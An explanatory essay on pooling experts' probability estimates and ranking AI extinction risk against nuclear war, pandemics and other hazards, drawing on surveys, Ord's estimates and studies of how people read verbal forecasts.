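# Pooling expert judgments and ranking AI against other catastrophic risks: the case for numbers and its critics

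## What pooling and ranking mean, and the argument in brief

Several fields study events that could kill a large share of humanity or ruin its long-term future. These usually include nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers in these fields often ask experts for probabilities. Suppose one expert puts the chance of human extinction from AI this century at 5% and another puts it at 0.1%. Pooling means combining the two answers into one figure. Ranking means comparing the figure for AI with figures for nuclear war and pandemics to see which is largest.

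People disagree about whether experts should supply such numbers at all. Hazards can be grouped together without them. In May 2023, for example, many well-known AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement, which *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) quotes in full, gives no probabilities and does not rank the three dangers.

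### Probability as degree of belief

Some probabilities are frequencies, which come from counting how often something has happened under similar conditions. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 66 sources on threats to humanity and found frequency estimates for hazards with a historical record, such as asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to count, and every source that dealt with AI relied at least partly on opinion.

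A probability of AI catastrophe is therefore a degree of belief, or credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the classic way to measure one. Imagine a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A person's credence is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell that ticket, so a credence of 5% means five cents. Nobody would be around to collect on a bet on extinction, so philosophers ask what price she regards as fair, whether or not she bets. She may also have no single price. If she would buy at one cent but sell only at twenty, her belief is imprecise, and she can't report that on a questionnaire that accepts only one number.

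Stated probabilities also have to be consistent with one another. When they break the rules of probability, a bettor can assemble a set of bets that loses the person money whatever happens. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, written by a technical product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, gives the example of a sceptic who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million. The sceptic also gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the existential risk estimate to one in a thousand if the attack came. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000 to the total, ten times the sceptic's starting figure. Nobody could have spotted the problem if the example had used "very unlikely" and "unlikely" instead of numbers, which is a small point in favour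 of the paper's thesis.

Consistent probabilities can still be inaccurate, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can give absurd claims a probability of 1 and still obey every rule. To get closer to the truth, people adopt the probabilities of those who know more. If a trusted weather forecaster gives rain a 10% chance, a sensible listener does too. But when two trusted forecasters disagree, the listener can't adopt both numbers and has to combine them into one.

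### Odds, medians and means

A probability can be written as a percentage, as "1 in *n*" or as odds. A 5% probability is 1 in 20, meaning the event happens in 1 of every 20 equally likely cases. The odds are 1 to 19 because it happens in 1 case for every 19 in which it doesn't. In general, a probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), and odds of *o* correspond to a probability of *o*/(1 + *o*).

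| Percentage | Chance | Odds in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 |
| 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 to 19 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 1 to 9 |
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 |
| 90% | 9 in 10 | 9 to 1 |

Large differences between small probabilities are easy to miss. A 1% risk is a hundred times as large as a 0.01% risk, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that people without much quantitative training tend to treat both as negligible.

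The median of a set of answers is the middle one when they are sorted by size, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. If five hypothetical experts answer 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 50%, the median is 2% and the mean is 11.7%. If the most worried expert goes up to 90%, the median stays at 2% but the mean rises to 19.7%, which is far from any of the five answers. The median, however, can fail to reflect a large, alarmed minority. It would still be 2% if the fourth expert switched from 5% to 60%. Other pooling rules combine the odds and give different results.

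Beard and colleagues mention a further oddity of medians, which is that the pooled risk can depend on whether researchers multiply probabilities before or after pooling them. Suppose researchers ask three hypothetical experts for the chance that someone builds superintelligent AI and, separately, for the chance that it would then cause extinction. The experts answer 90% and 10%, 50% and 1%, and 10% and 20%. The median answers are 50% and 10%, which multiply to 5%. Multiplying each expert's two answers first gives 9%, 0.5% and 2%, and the median of those is 2%.

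### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Extinction is the death of all or nearly all humans. Some surveys set a number, such as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom seems to have introduced the idea in a 2002 paper, according to *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* includes a table of existential risks, counts unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia alongside extinction.

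Global catastrophe is the loosest of the three terms. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković applied it to anything that might seriously damage human well-being worldwide, and *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* notes that other definitions differ substantially. Forecasting tournaments need a countable outcome, so they define it as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

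The categories overlap only partly. A plague that killed 15% of humanity in two years would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. A permanent world dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe even if it killed relatively few people. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) describes such a case, in which a totalitarian regime stays in power permanently because it controls advanced AI.

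The choice between "extinction" and "existential catastrophe" probably matters more for AI than for the other hazards. Nuclear war and pandemics do their damage mostly by killing, but accounts of AI catastrophe include futures in which people live on without controlling what happens to them. An expert who expects AI to take control from humanity without killing it will give a low probability of extinction and a high probability of existential catastrophe, and the two answers are consistent. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* recommends saying "extinction" when one means extinction.

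Experts' probabilities of existential catastrophe can also depend on their values. Greaves argues that the replacement of humans by another type of entity, including AI, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the successors are intelligent and sentient. Someone who accepts this can expect human extinction without expecting an existential catastrophe, so two experts could agree on every fact about the future and still report different probabilities. In an earlier exchange about how to quantify such risks, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) raised the related worry in *Existential Risk Assessment* that "existential catastrophe" can be a value judgment or a plain description.

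That exchange was with Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, whose *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020) points out that the probability of a catastrophe depends on how bad an event must be to count. For any one hazard, it is the chance that the event happens multiplied by the chance that it would then be bad enough to count. For example, if the chance of a nuclear war were 10% and one such war in ten would end civilisation, the risk of collapse would be 1%. If one in a thousand would end the species, the risk of extinction would be 0.01%. "The risk from nuclear war" could refer to any of these three figures.

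### The argument for numbers

In premise form the argument runs as follows.

1. Decisions about catastrophic risk draw on many people's judgments and involve several hazards at once.
2. Combining judgments, or comparing hazards, requires a common scale.
3. Words such as "serious" and "unlikely" do not supply one, because readers attach different meanings to them.
4. Numerical probabilities do supply one.
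5. So experts should state numerical probabilities.

Beard and colleagues defend something close to the first two premises. They argue that research and prevention have to follow priorities, and that some choices trade one risk against another, as when a technology could both prevent harm and cause it. Baum agrees only in part. He thinks a number matters when it would change a decision, and that a measure that lowers a risk with no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. This is right, but dividing a fixed budget between asteroids and AI does have a downside, because every dollar spent on one can't be spent on the other.

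The second premise is vaguer than it looks, because the scale a decision requires depends on what people want to do with the answers. Calculating a mean requires a scale with meaningful distances between its points, while finding a median only requires putting the answers in order. If five experts answer "low", "low", "medium", "high" and "high", the median is "medium", even though nobody gave a number.

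### The objection

A common unit is not a common quantity. The height and the width of a door are both in metres, and anybody can average them, but the result describes neither. Critics of pooled and ranked risk figures think something similar happens with percentages:

1. An average or a ranking is informative only if its inputs answer the same question on comparable grounds.
2. Probabilities of catastrophe differ in the outcome and the period they cover, and in the people and evidence behind them.
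3. Writing each of them as a percentage leaves those differences in place.
4. So the average or ranking inherits the differences, and the shared unit hides them.

Estimates of AI risk can refer to different outcomes, as Ord's figure for "unaligned AI" shows. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists five kinds of AI failure and notes that it is unclear which of them the figure covers. They include a system that seizes power for itself, one that faithfully serves a malicious operator, and one that destabilises nuclear strategy as a side effect. The most comparable estimates come from an informal 2008 survey, which asked about extinction before 2100, while Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years.

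Narayanan and Kapoor also contrast the evidence for AI risk with the evidence for asteroid risk. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests, with some physics, help to show how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. For AI, the unknowns concern technology and governance, and no comparable model exists. Putting estimates for the two risks in the same column wrongly implies that they were produced in the same way.

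Defenders of numbers can answer the part of the objection about evidence. A credence already reflects thin evidence, since someone who knows she knows little about AI has allowed for that in saying 10%. If she must divide a budget today, that is the estimate she has to go on. This is a good reply, but two equal credences can still differ in how far they would move when new information arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor cite earlier work arguing that forecasts with the same estimate may call for different policies if only one has a sound basis. The reply also doesn't answer the part about outcomes, because a credence about extinction, however carefully formed, is not a credence about dystopia.

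### Pooling across people and comparing across hazards

The argument asks numbers to do two jobs, and they can fail at one while managing the other.

Pooling combines many people's answers to one question. Beard and colleagues give the standard reason to expect this to work, which is that people's errors tend to cancel if each person has some slight signal of the truth and judges independently. The standard worry is that experts who read the same papers and attend the same conferences don't judge independently. They may share a bias, and adding more of them won't remove it. Ranking hazards means putting the answers to several questions in order, and the worry there is that the questions may not be comparable.

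An error in pooling doesn't always affect the ranking, and a ranking can be unreliable even when a pooled figure is sound. If a panel overestimates every danger fivefold, its pooled figure for AI is badly wrong, but its ranking is unaffected. If the panel's judgment of AI is excellent but the figure for asteroids comes from another source, with a different threshold and end date, only the ranking is suspect. Some objections apply to both pooling and ranking. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who go into AI research or forecasting are more worried about AI in particular than other people are. Such a bias would raise both AI's pooled figure and its place in the ranking.

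### Three positions

Beard and colleagues hold that numbers are needed, although they harshly criticize the quality of many existing estimates. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* also holds that numbers are needed, and treats a crowd's forecast as a way of combining many people's partial models of the world.

Others think ordered words and scales are enough. A panel can sort hazards into low, medium and high, or say that one deserves attention alongside another, as the signatories of the 2023 statement on AI risk did. One argument for stopping there is that people tend to turn numbers back into words anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15%. They would apply that label to a figure about a thousand times smaller.

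Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that the combined figures mislead. They object to governments imposing burdensome restrictions based on numbers that nobody can justify to the people affected. They do not object in principle to giving a unique event a probability, and they think forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision-makers.

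## The case that words cannot be averaged

Suppose one expert calls an AI catastrophe "likely" and another calls it "possible". Nobody can average these answers without first giving each word a value. "Likely" has a conventional reading. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, consulted three reviews of how people interpret such terms and put the average at about 70%. "Possible" is harder to assign a value because, strictly speaking, it is true of anything with a probability above zero. If an analyst takes "likely" as 70%, reading "possible" as 5% gives an average of 37.5%, and reading it as 50% gives 60%. The analyst's reading of one word can therefore move the pooled answer from "probably not" to "probably", even though the experts' answers haven't changed.

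The average interpretation of a phrase doesn't establish what a particular speaker meant, either. Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), in *Combining verbal forecasts*, asked members of the public to turn phrases into percentages. Answers for "rather unlikely" averaged 27%, with a standard deviation of 18.5 percentage points, so answers near 10% or 45% would not have been unusual. Some official bodies publish scales that assign each word a range of percentages, but Dhami and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, argue that the words stay imprecise even then.

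A median, unlike a mean, requires only that the answers can be put in order. It works for answers such as "low", "medium" and "high" because everyone picks from one list whose order is fixed in advance. Experts who write their own sentences have no such list, and it isn't obvious whether "a real possibility" ranks above or below "a serious risk".

### Averaging and counting

Readers routinely combine verbal forecasts without assigning numbers to them. *Combining Probability Forecasts* (Mislavsky and Gaertig, 2022) reports eight experiments, with 7,334 participants, on how they do it. The paper distinguishes averaging, which leaves a reader close to the average of the advisers' forecasts, from counting, in which the reader treats each further forecast as an extra reason and ends up closer to certainty than any of the advisers.

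In one experiment, participants judged how likely a company's stock was to be worth more in a year, after seeing forecasts from two fictional financial advisers. For some participants, both advisers said that a rise was "rather likely", and for others, both gave a probability of 60% to 69%. Participants answered on a ten-point scale from "nearly impossible" to "nearly certain", on which either forecast corresponded to a 7. Anyone who answered 8, 9 or 10 was therefore more confident of a rise than both advisers. According to a summary from Chicago Booth, Gaertig's business school, more than 29% of those who read words gave one of these higher answers, compared with a little over 10% of those who read numbers.

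Mislavsky and Gaertig found the same pattern when they changed the set-up. It appeared with real events, including upcoming baseball games, and when participants had money at stake on a football result. It also appeared whether the forecasts arrived together or one after the other. Below 50%, two advisers who said "rather unlikely" left participants more doubtful than either adviser. The effect extended to people's choices as consumers. Dinerstein, in *How to Combine Experts' Predictions?*, an account of an earlier version of the paper, adds that the effect grew with the number of advisers up to about five and then levelled off.

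The paper's subtitle says that "likely and likely is very likely", which overstates the result. In the stock experiment, roughly seven in ten of the people who read words did not combine the forecasts that way. Switching from numbers to words changed the answer of about one participant in five. That is still a large effect for a format change that added no information, and it would matter to anyone who needs readers to draw the same conclusion from the same panel.

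### The direction of a phrase

Mislavsky and Gaertig used variants of "likely" and "unlikely", and concluded that words push people towards whichever end of the scale is nearer. Teigen and colleagues noticed that these phrases differ both in the probability they convey and in whether they draw attention to the event happening or not happening. "Rather likely" conveys a high probability and draws attention to the event happening, and "rather unlikely" does the reverse. Other phrases combine the two features differently. "There is a chance" conveys a lowish probability but draws attention to the event happening, while "it is not completely certain" conveys a higher probability but draws attention to the event not happening.

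They therefore repeated the stock experiment with 597 people from the UK and Ireland and added those two phrases. Each participant gave one rating after hearing an analyst's forecast and a second after hearing another analyst repeat it word for word.

| What both analysts said | Average reading of the phrase | Change after the second analyst (ten-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| "rather likely" | 68% | +1.01 |
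| "a chance" | 42% | +0.86 |
| "not completely certain" | 52% | −0.52 |
| "rather unlikely" | 27% | −0.66 |
| "60–70% likely" | – | +0.50 |
| "30–40% likely" | – | +0.55 |

Participants who heard "a chance" twice became more confident that the stock would rise, although they took the phrase to mean less than 50%. Those who heard "not completely certain" twice became less confident, although they took it to mean slightly more than 50%. So the direction of the phrase, rather than the probability it conveyed, predicted the shift in confidence.

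The same thing happened in a further study, in which the two analysts disagreed. People who judged "a chance" and "rather likely" separately gave figures that averaged 50%, while people who heard both phrases about one stock put the probability at 54%. For "rather unlikely" and "not completely certain", the separate figures averaged 40% and the combined judgment was 33%. The shifts are modest but go in opposite directions, so someone could steer an audience either way by choosing which phrases to use.

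The last two rows of the table show that people also became more confident after hearing the same percentage twice, by about half a point on the scale. Mislavsky and Gaertig had found very little of this. Teigen and colleagues suspect that this was because the earlier answer scale had a box marked with exactly the range the advisers had given, which made it too easy to tick that box again. On their own unmarked scale, positive phrases moved people a bit less than twice as far as numbers did. They conclude that the gap between words and numbers is smaller than the original paper suggested.

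### When counting is the right answer

Counting is sometimes correct. Suppose a listener starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. An adviser who also started at 50% studies some evidence and reaches 70%, or odds of 7 to 3, so the evidence has multiplied the odds by 7/3. If a second adviser goes from 50% to 70% on entirely separate evidence, the listener should multiply by 7/3 again, which gives odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%. If both advisers read the same report, the second adds no new information and the listener should stay at 70%.

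Averaging therefore produces too moderate a forecast when advisers know different things, while counting produces one that is too extreme when they know the same things. Statisticians who pool numerical forecasts sometimes correct for excess moderation by extremizing, which means moving the pooled figure further from 50%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* justifies this partly on the ground that each forecaster has only some of the evidence.

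So the experiments on stocks can't show that words mislead people unless we know what the advisers had read. *Combining Forecasts From Advisors* (Strueder and Windschitl, 2024) specified what each adviser had seen. Its 241 participants estimated a doubles team's chance of winning a tennis match, with the help of forecasts from two scouts. The organisers had paired the players at random, so one player's skill gave no clue to the other's. In some matches each scout had watched a different player, and in others both scouts had watched both players. Some participants saw the scouts' forecasts only as phrases such as "rather likely", and others saw them only as percentages such as 70%.

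After hearing from the second scout, people sensibly moved further towards the nearer extreme when the scouts had watched different players (by an average of 0.38 points on a nine-point scale) than when they had watched the same ones (0.22). They also moved further when the scouts used words (0.45) than when they used numbers (0.15). Strueder and Windschitl had expected people given numbers to fall back on averaging and overlook whether the scouts' evidence was separate. But the two effects did not interact, and people given numbers took the separateness of the evidence into account to the same degree as people given words.

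This result is awkward for both sides. A defender of numbers can point out that people drew different conclusions from the same two scouts, with the same evidence, depending on the format, so at least one format must have misled them. But the data don't show which one. When the scouts had watched different players, the people who counted words may have been closer to the truth than the people who averaged percentages.

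### Whether numbers leave the choice open to inspection

Defenders of numbers usually reply that numbers make the choice between averaging and counting visible, while with words people make that choice without noticing. The tennis experiment gives little support to this as a description of how listeners think, but the reply is stronger as a claim about procedure. If researchers publish fifty percentages and say that they took the median, a critic who thinks the experts had separate evidence can download the list and apply a different formula. The critic can't do that with a reader's impression that several experts sounded worried.

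The advantage depends on somebody doing the calculation. Teigen and colleagues gave participants one analyst's forecast of 30–40% and another's of 60–70%, and participants combined the two in their heads. Those who heard the lower forecast first ended at 6.1 on the ten-point scale, while those who heard it second ended at 4.7. The order should have made no difference, since both groups received the same information. Order also mattered for verbal forecasts, but less, perhaps because those forecasts were closer together.

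*Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* (Mandel, Dhami and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments, one with only 26 participants, in which people averaged and multiplied sets of four probabilities. Intelligence analysts and non-experts were both more accurate with exact figures such as 0.75 than with words, partly because exact figures led them to calculate when they might otherwise have guessed. People did no better with ranges such as "0.70 to 0.80" than with words.

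That last finding limits the case for numbers, because an expert with an imprecise belief about AI can honestly report it only as a range. A computer can easily pool ranges, but a person who has to combine several of them apparently does no better than with words. The benefit comes from point estimates, which many experts would have to invent.

There is better evidence that words hide disagreement. Teigen and colleagues' participants tended to think that two analysts agreed when one said "a chance" and the other "rather likely", but that they disagreed when they gave 30–40% and 60–70%. The percentages were somewhat further apart than people's readings of the phrases, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a reader who mistakes a split panel for a consensus misses a disagreement that a list of numbers would have shown.

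But a list of numbers can leave out information that words supply. Suppose two experts both start at 1% for extinction from AI, study separate evidence and arrive at 5%. Each has multiplied the odds by about 5.2, so a listener who also started at 1% and applies both updates arrives at about 22%. Now suppose the experts and the listener all started at 10%, and the experts' separate evidence brought them down to 5%. The same calculation brings the listener down to about 2.4%. In both cases the questionnaire records two answers of 5%, and their average is 5%.

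Ordinary speech may distinguish the two cases. Teigen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people more often called a 30% chance of rain "unlikely" if it had fallen from 50% than if it had risen from 10%. After a rise, a phrase like "a small chance" seemed to fit better. If experts choose their phrases in the same way, a listener who raises their estimate on hearing "a small chance" twice, and lowers it on hearing "unlikely" twice, is moving in the correct direction. Counting by direction may therefore be more reasonable than it looks, but words remain a poor basis for pooling because they don't show how far to move. Researchers who want to treat the evidence of the experts they survey as separate should ask for their initial estimates as well as their final ones.

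### Three experts on AI

Three experts on a hypothetical panel are asked whether AI will cause human extinction this century. The first calls it "a real possibility", the second "unlikely" and the third "a serious risk". An editor wants a single figure for the panel and asks two assistants to translate the experts' words into numbers.

One assistant goes by everyday usage. She puts "unlikely" at 20%, the average reading Collins and Mandel took from the reviews. She puts "a real possibility" at 40%, close to what people understood by "a chance", and "a serious risk" a little higher, at 50%. The other assistant takes the subject into account. He reasons that a 10% chance that everybody dies is surely a serious risk, and that 5% is enough to make it a real possibility. He leaves "unlikely" at 20%, since that is well below half.

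| Expert's words | Everyday reading | Reading adjusted to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| "a real possibility" | 40% | 5% |
| "unlikely" | 20% | 20% |
| "a serious risk" | 50% | 10% |
| **Median** | **40%** | **10%** |

Both translations are defensible, but one median is four times the other, and each belongs to a different expert. The expert who said "unlikely" is the least worried of the three under the everyday reading and the most worried under the adjusted reading, so the panel has no median even in the loose sense that only requires putting the experts in order. If the second assistant decides that "unlikely" must mean something like 1% when the subject is extinction, his median drops again, to 5%.

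The obvious remedy is to call the experts and ask what they meant. Surveys of AI researchers do much the same when they ask for a percentage. The experts may well have had no percentage in mind and will make one up on the phone, as a critic of numbers might object. But the editor would do no better with the assistants' percentages, which are also made up, by people who know less about AI.

"A serious risk" is the hardest of the three phrases to translate, because it mixes the outcome's probability with its severity and also sounds like a call to act. Collins and Mandel found a similar mixture in milder language. In their second experiment, a financial adviser's verbal forecasts conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, and numerical forecasts did the opposite. They suggest that experts should give forecasts as numbers and advice as reasoned argument. The third expert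 on the AI panel could then say 2% and still argue that a 2% risk is intolerable.

### From stocks and tennis to extinction

None of these experiments concerned a catastrophe. The participants, mostly members of the public recruited online, judged stocks and sports in English. The advisers gave identical or fairly close forecasts, and the probabilities were moderate. In the trials that Strueder and Windschitl analysed, no scout gave a probability below 10%, and the lowest percentage that Teigen and colleagues used was 30%. Experts on AI can differ by a factor of fifty or more, and many of their estimates are below 10%. None of the studies tested whether people average or count two percentages that small.

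The logical argument that words cannot be averaged doesn't depend on experiments, and it gets stronger as probabilities get smaller. Between 20% and 80%, translating a word into the wrong percentage might introduce an error of a factor of two or three. But "very unlikely" could mean 5% or one in a million, and an average of percentages would depend almost entirely on which of these the translator picked.

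The finding about direction probably carries over too, since it depends on how a phrase is worded, not on its subject. An expert who believes the probability is 5% could say either "there is a chance that AI will kill everyone" or "it is unlikely that AI will kill everyone." A newspaper reader who saw three experts use the first phrase would plausibly be more alarmed than one who saw three use the second. However, Strueder and Windschitl warn that the effect of format may differ in other languages and cultures, which matters because discussion of AI risk is international.

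Counting worried experts is more likely to be a mistake with statements about AI than counting scouts was in the tennis experiment. Participants in that experiment knew exactly which players each scout had watched, and Strueder and Windschitl note that earlier studies, in which the overlap between sources was less obvious, generally found people insensitive to it. A reader of several such statements rarely learns which arguments the experts share, and experts who have read the same papers are like two scouts who watched the same players. A reader who counts the fifth worried expert as a fifth piece of evidence will then be too confident.

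Researchers who collect percentages and compute a median avoid this mistake, because no step relies on anyone's impression. The experiments therefore apply mainly to people who form a view by listening to experts, without a survey, such as ministers, journalists and voters.

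## The case that only numbers can rank AI beside nuclear war and pandemics

A minister may hear a computer scientist call AI "a serious risk" and a virologist say the same of engineered viruses. She can't tell from this which danger is larger, or whether one is twice or a thousand times the other. One remedy is to put both questions to the same people and ask for percentages. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, did so at a conference in Oxford in July 2008, which brought together scholars from many disciplines. Their informal questionnaire asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. These were the median answers:

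| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
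| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

The median for extinction from any cause was 19%.

At the lowest threshold, a million deaths, AI ranked among the smaller dangers on the list, behind even nuclear terrorism. For extinction, it tied for first with weapons based on molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical way of building things molecule by molecule. The median for nuclear war falls from 30% for a million deaths to 1% for extinction, presumably because respondents expected most nuclear wars to leave survivors. The median for AI falls only from 10% to 5%, with no drop between a billion deaths and extinction. Respondents seem to have thought that an AI capable of killing a billion people would probably kill everyone.

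The participants could have ranked the hazards in words, but that ranking would not have shown that they considered extinction from AI five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war and a hundred times as likely as extinction from a natural pandemic.

Sandberg and Bostrom tell readers to treat the results with caution. They excluded blank answers, although some people may have meant them as zeros, which would make the medians too high. They also suspect unpacking bias, the tendency to judge a danger more likely when its parts are listed. They don't give the number of respondents. The questionnaire had no row for climate change or asteroids, which several people wrote in, so the table ranks only the hazards that the organisers included.

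### Ord's table

Toby Ord, who worked at the institute that had hosted the conference, published a much fuller list in *The Precipice* in 2020. He opens the chapter by defending the use of numbers. He objects that phrases such as "highly unlikely" are ambiguous and that their meaning shifts with the stakes. Calling something highly unlikely usually suggests that people can ignore it, but nobody should ignore a one-in-fifty chance of losing everything. Finally, he argues that people can't think clearly about the relative sizes of risks without numbers.

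Ord's own estimates illustrate that last reason. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in a million from an asteroid or comet and one in thirty from an engineered pandemic. Many people would call both events highly unlikely, yet he thinks the second is about 33,000 times as probable as the first.

Aird (2020), in a database of published estimates of existential risk, transcribed most of the table. The main rows are these:

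| Cause of existential catastrophe in the next 100 years | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks of human origin | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks of human origin | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
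| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

"Other risks of human origin" is a mixed group that includes permanent dystopia, nanotechnology and radical scientific experiments.

The individual risks in Ord's table are roughly consistent with his total of "1 in 6", or about 17%, given how heavily he rounded. If the hazards are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 9/10 × 29/30 × 29/30 × 49/50 and so on down the table, which comes to about 82% and leaves a total risk of about 18%.

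Risk Frontiers' *Ranking of Potential Causes of Human Extinction* gives the calculation behind the AI row. Ord takes the typical expert view to be a 50% chance that someone develops AI smarter than humans this century. He then uses an 80% chance that humanity survives its arrival and stays in control, a figure he takes from people who work on making such AI safe. The risk is therefore 50% × 20%, or 10%. Both inputs are opinions, so the result isn't a measurement, but readers can substitute their own views. Someone who now considers such AI 95% likely this century, and accepts the 80% figure, would get 19%.

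### How precise the table is

Ord says that the estimates show only the right order of magnitude and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. These two caveats are nearly the same, because rounding a number to the nearest power of ten changes it by a factor of at most √10, or about 3.2.

With a margin of a factor of three, Ord's 10% for AI could be anything from about 3% to 30%, and his 3.3% for engineered pandemics anything from about 1% to 10%. The ranges overlap, so by his own account he can't be sure that AI belongs above engineered pandemics. Nuclear war, at 0.1%, could be as high as 0.3%, which is still a tenth of the lowest figure for AI. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* argues that a factor of three is surprisingly narrow for this subject. If the true margin is a factor of ten, the bottom of the range for AI and the top of the range for nuclear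 war meet at 1%. So the table supports ranking AI above nuclear war fairly firmly, but it hardly supports ranking AI above engineered pandemics. A ranked list without numbers would have made the two claims look equally secure.

Ord's estimates already assume that societies will respond as the risks grow, and he says they would be substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual. He compares the present course to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expects humanity to remove in time. This is a reasonable way to forecast, but it makes the table risky to use as a guide to spending. A hazard may have a low figure because Ord expects people to work hard on it, and if a government cut that work because the figure was low, the estimate would no longer hold.

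### What critics can do with the numbers

Fodor (2020), in *Critical Review of The Precipice*, disputes Ord's claim that the present century is one of unprecedented danger. That claim depends heavily on Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics, which account for about 13 of the 17 percentage points in his total. Fodor's own estimates, recorded in Aird's database, are 0.05% for existential risk from unaligned AI and 0.0002% for extinction from engineered pandemics. He gave these figures to show how far he disagreed with Ord, but asked readers not to take them very seriously because he didn't believe anyone had enough information to make sensible estimates.

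Fodor's figure for AI is 200 times lower than Ord's, and his figure for engineered pandemics is about 17,000 times lower. If both had used only words, readers would have learned that Fodor was less worried, but probably not that the two disagreed more about pandemics. Some of the difference comes from what Fodor counted, since his pandemic figure covers only extinction and his AI figure covers only one route to catastrophe. Fodor doubts that such numbers mean much, but he still found them the best way to express the size of the disagreement.

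Ord plays down smaller differences between estimates. He imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at 1 in 100, and says it wouldn't take much evidence to move someone from that figure to his own 1 in 10. He adds that an existential risk of either size would be a key global priority. If 1% and 10% call for the same response, there is less reason to want a precise ranking, even though AI would drop below engineered pandemics at 1%.

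### Ord's revision in 2024

Ord returned to four of his estimates in a February 2024 talk, published as *The Precipice Revisited*. He described the direction in which the risks had changed but gave no new numbers, saying the old ones were so heavily rounded that "none of them have moved that far".

Climate risk was down. Emissions were heading well below the worst of the standard scenarios, and climate scientists had narrowed their likely range for the warming caused by doubling carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made extreme warming less probable. Nuclear risk was up because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms treaty between Russia and the United States, and a collapse in funding for work on arms control. He called the picture on pandemics mixed because Covid had exposed weak institutions but had also shown that scientists could produce several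 vaccines within a year.

Ord's view of AI was also mixed. He thought that racing between large companies had made matters worse and that governments' new interest had made them better. He found the shift from game-playing systems to language models partly reassuring, because language models aren't inherently agents. He also thought their abilities might level off near the human level because they learn from human writing, but that looks much less likely at the end of 2026 than it did when he gave the talk.

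Ord's choice of words over numbers is a small concession to the critics. In the 2020 table, nuclear war and climate change were tied at 1 in 1,000. In the talk, he described the risk from nuclear war as "up" and the risk from climate change as "down", so anyone following him should now rank nuclear war higher. He could have written 0.2% and 0.05%, but those figures would have implied more precision than he thought he had.

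### One panel, matched questions

Ord's table has a single author, and comparisons between it and the 2008 survey are shaky because the respondents, the end date and the outcome all differ. In 2008, for instance, nanotechnology weapons were level with AI at 5%, while in 2020 Ord gave nanotechnology only part of a row totalling 2%. That drop doesn't necessarily mean that specialists had stopped worrying about nanotechnology.

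The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, dealt with several of these problems. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports the results. The 169 participants included 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and related subjects, and 89 superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with a tested record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly about politics and economics.

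The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and after that in mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's arguments before its members made their final forecasts. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would bring the two groups' forecasts together.

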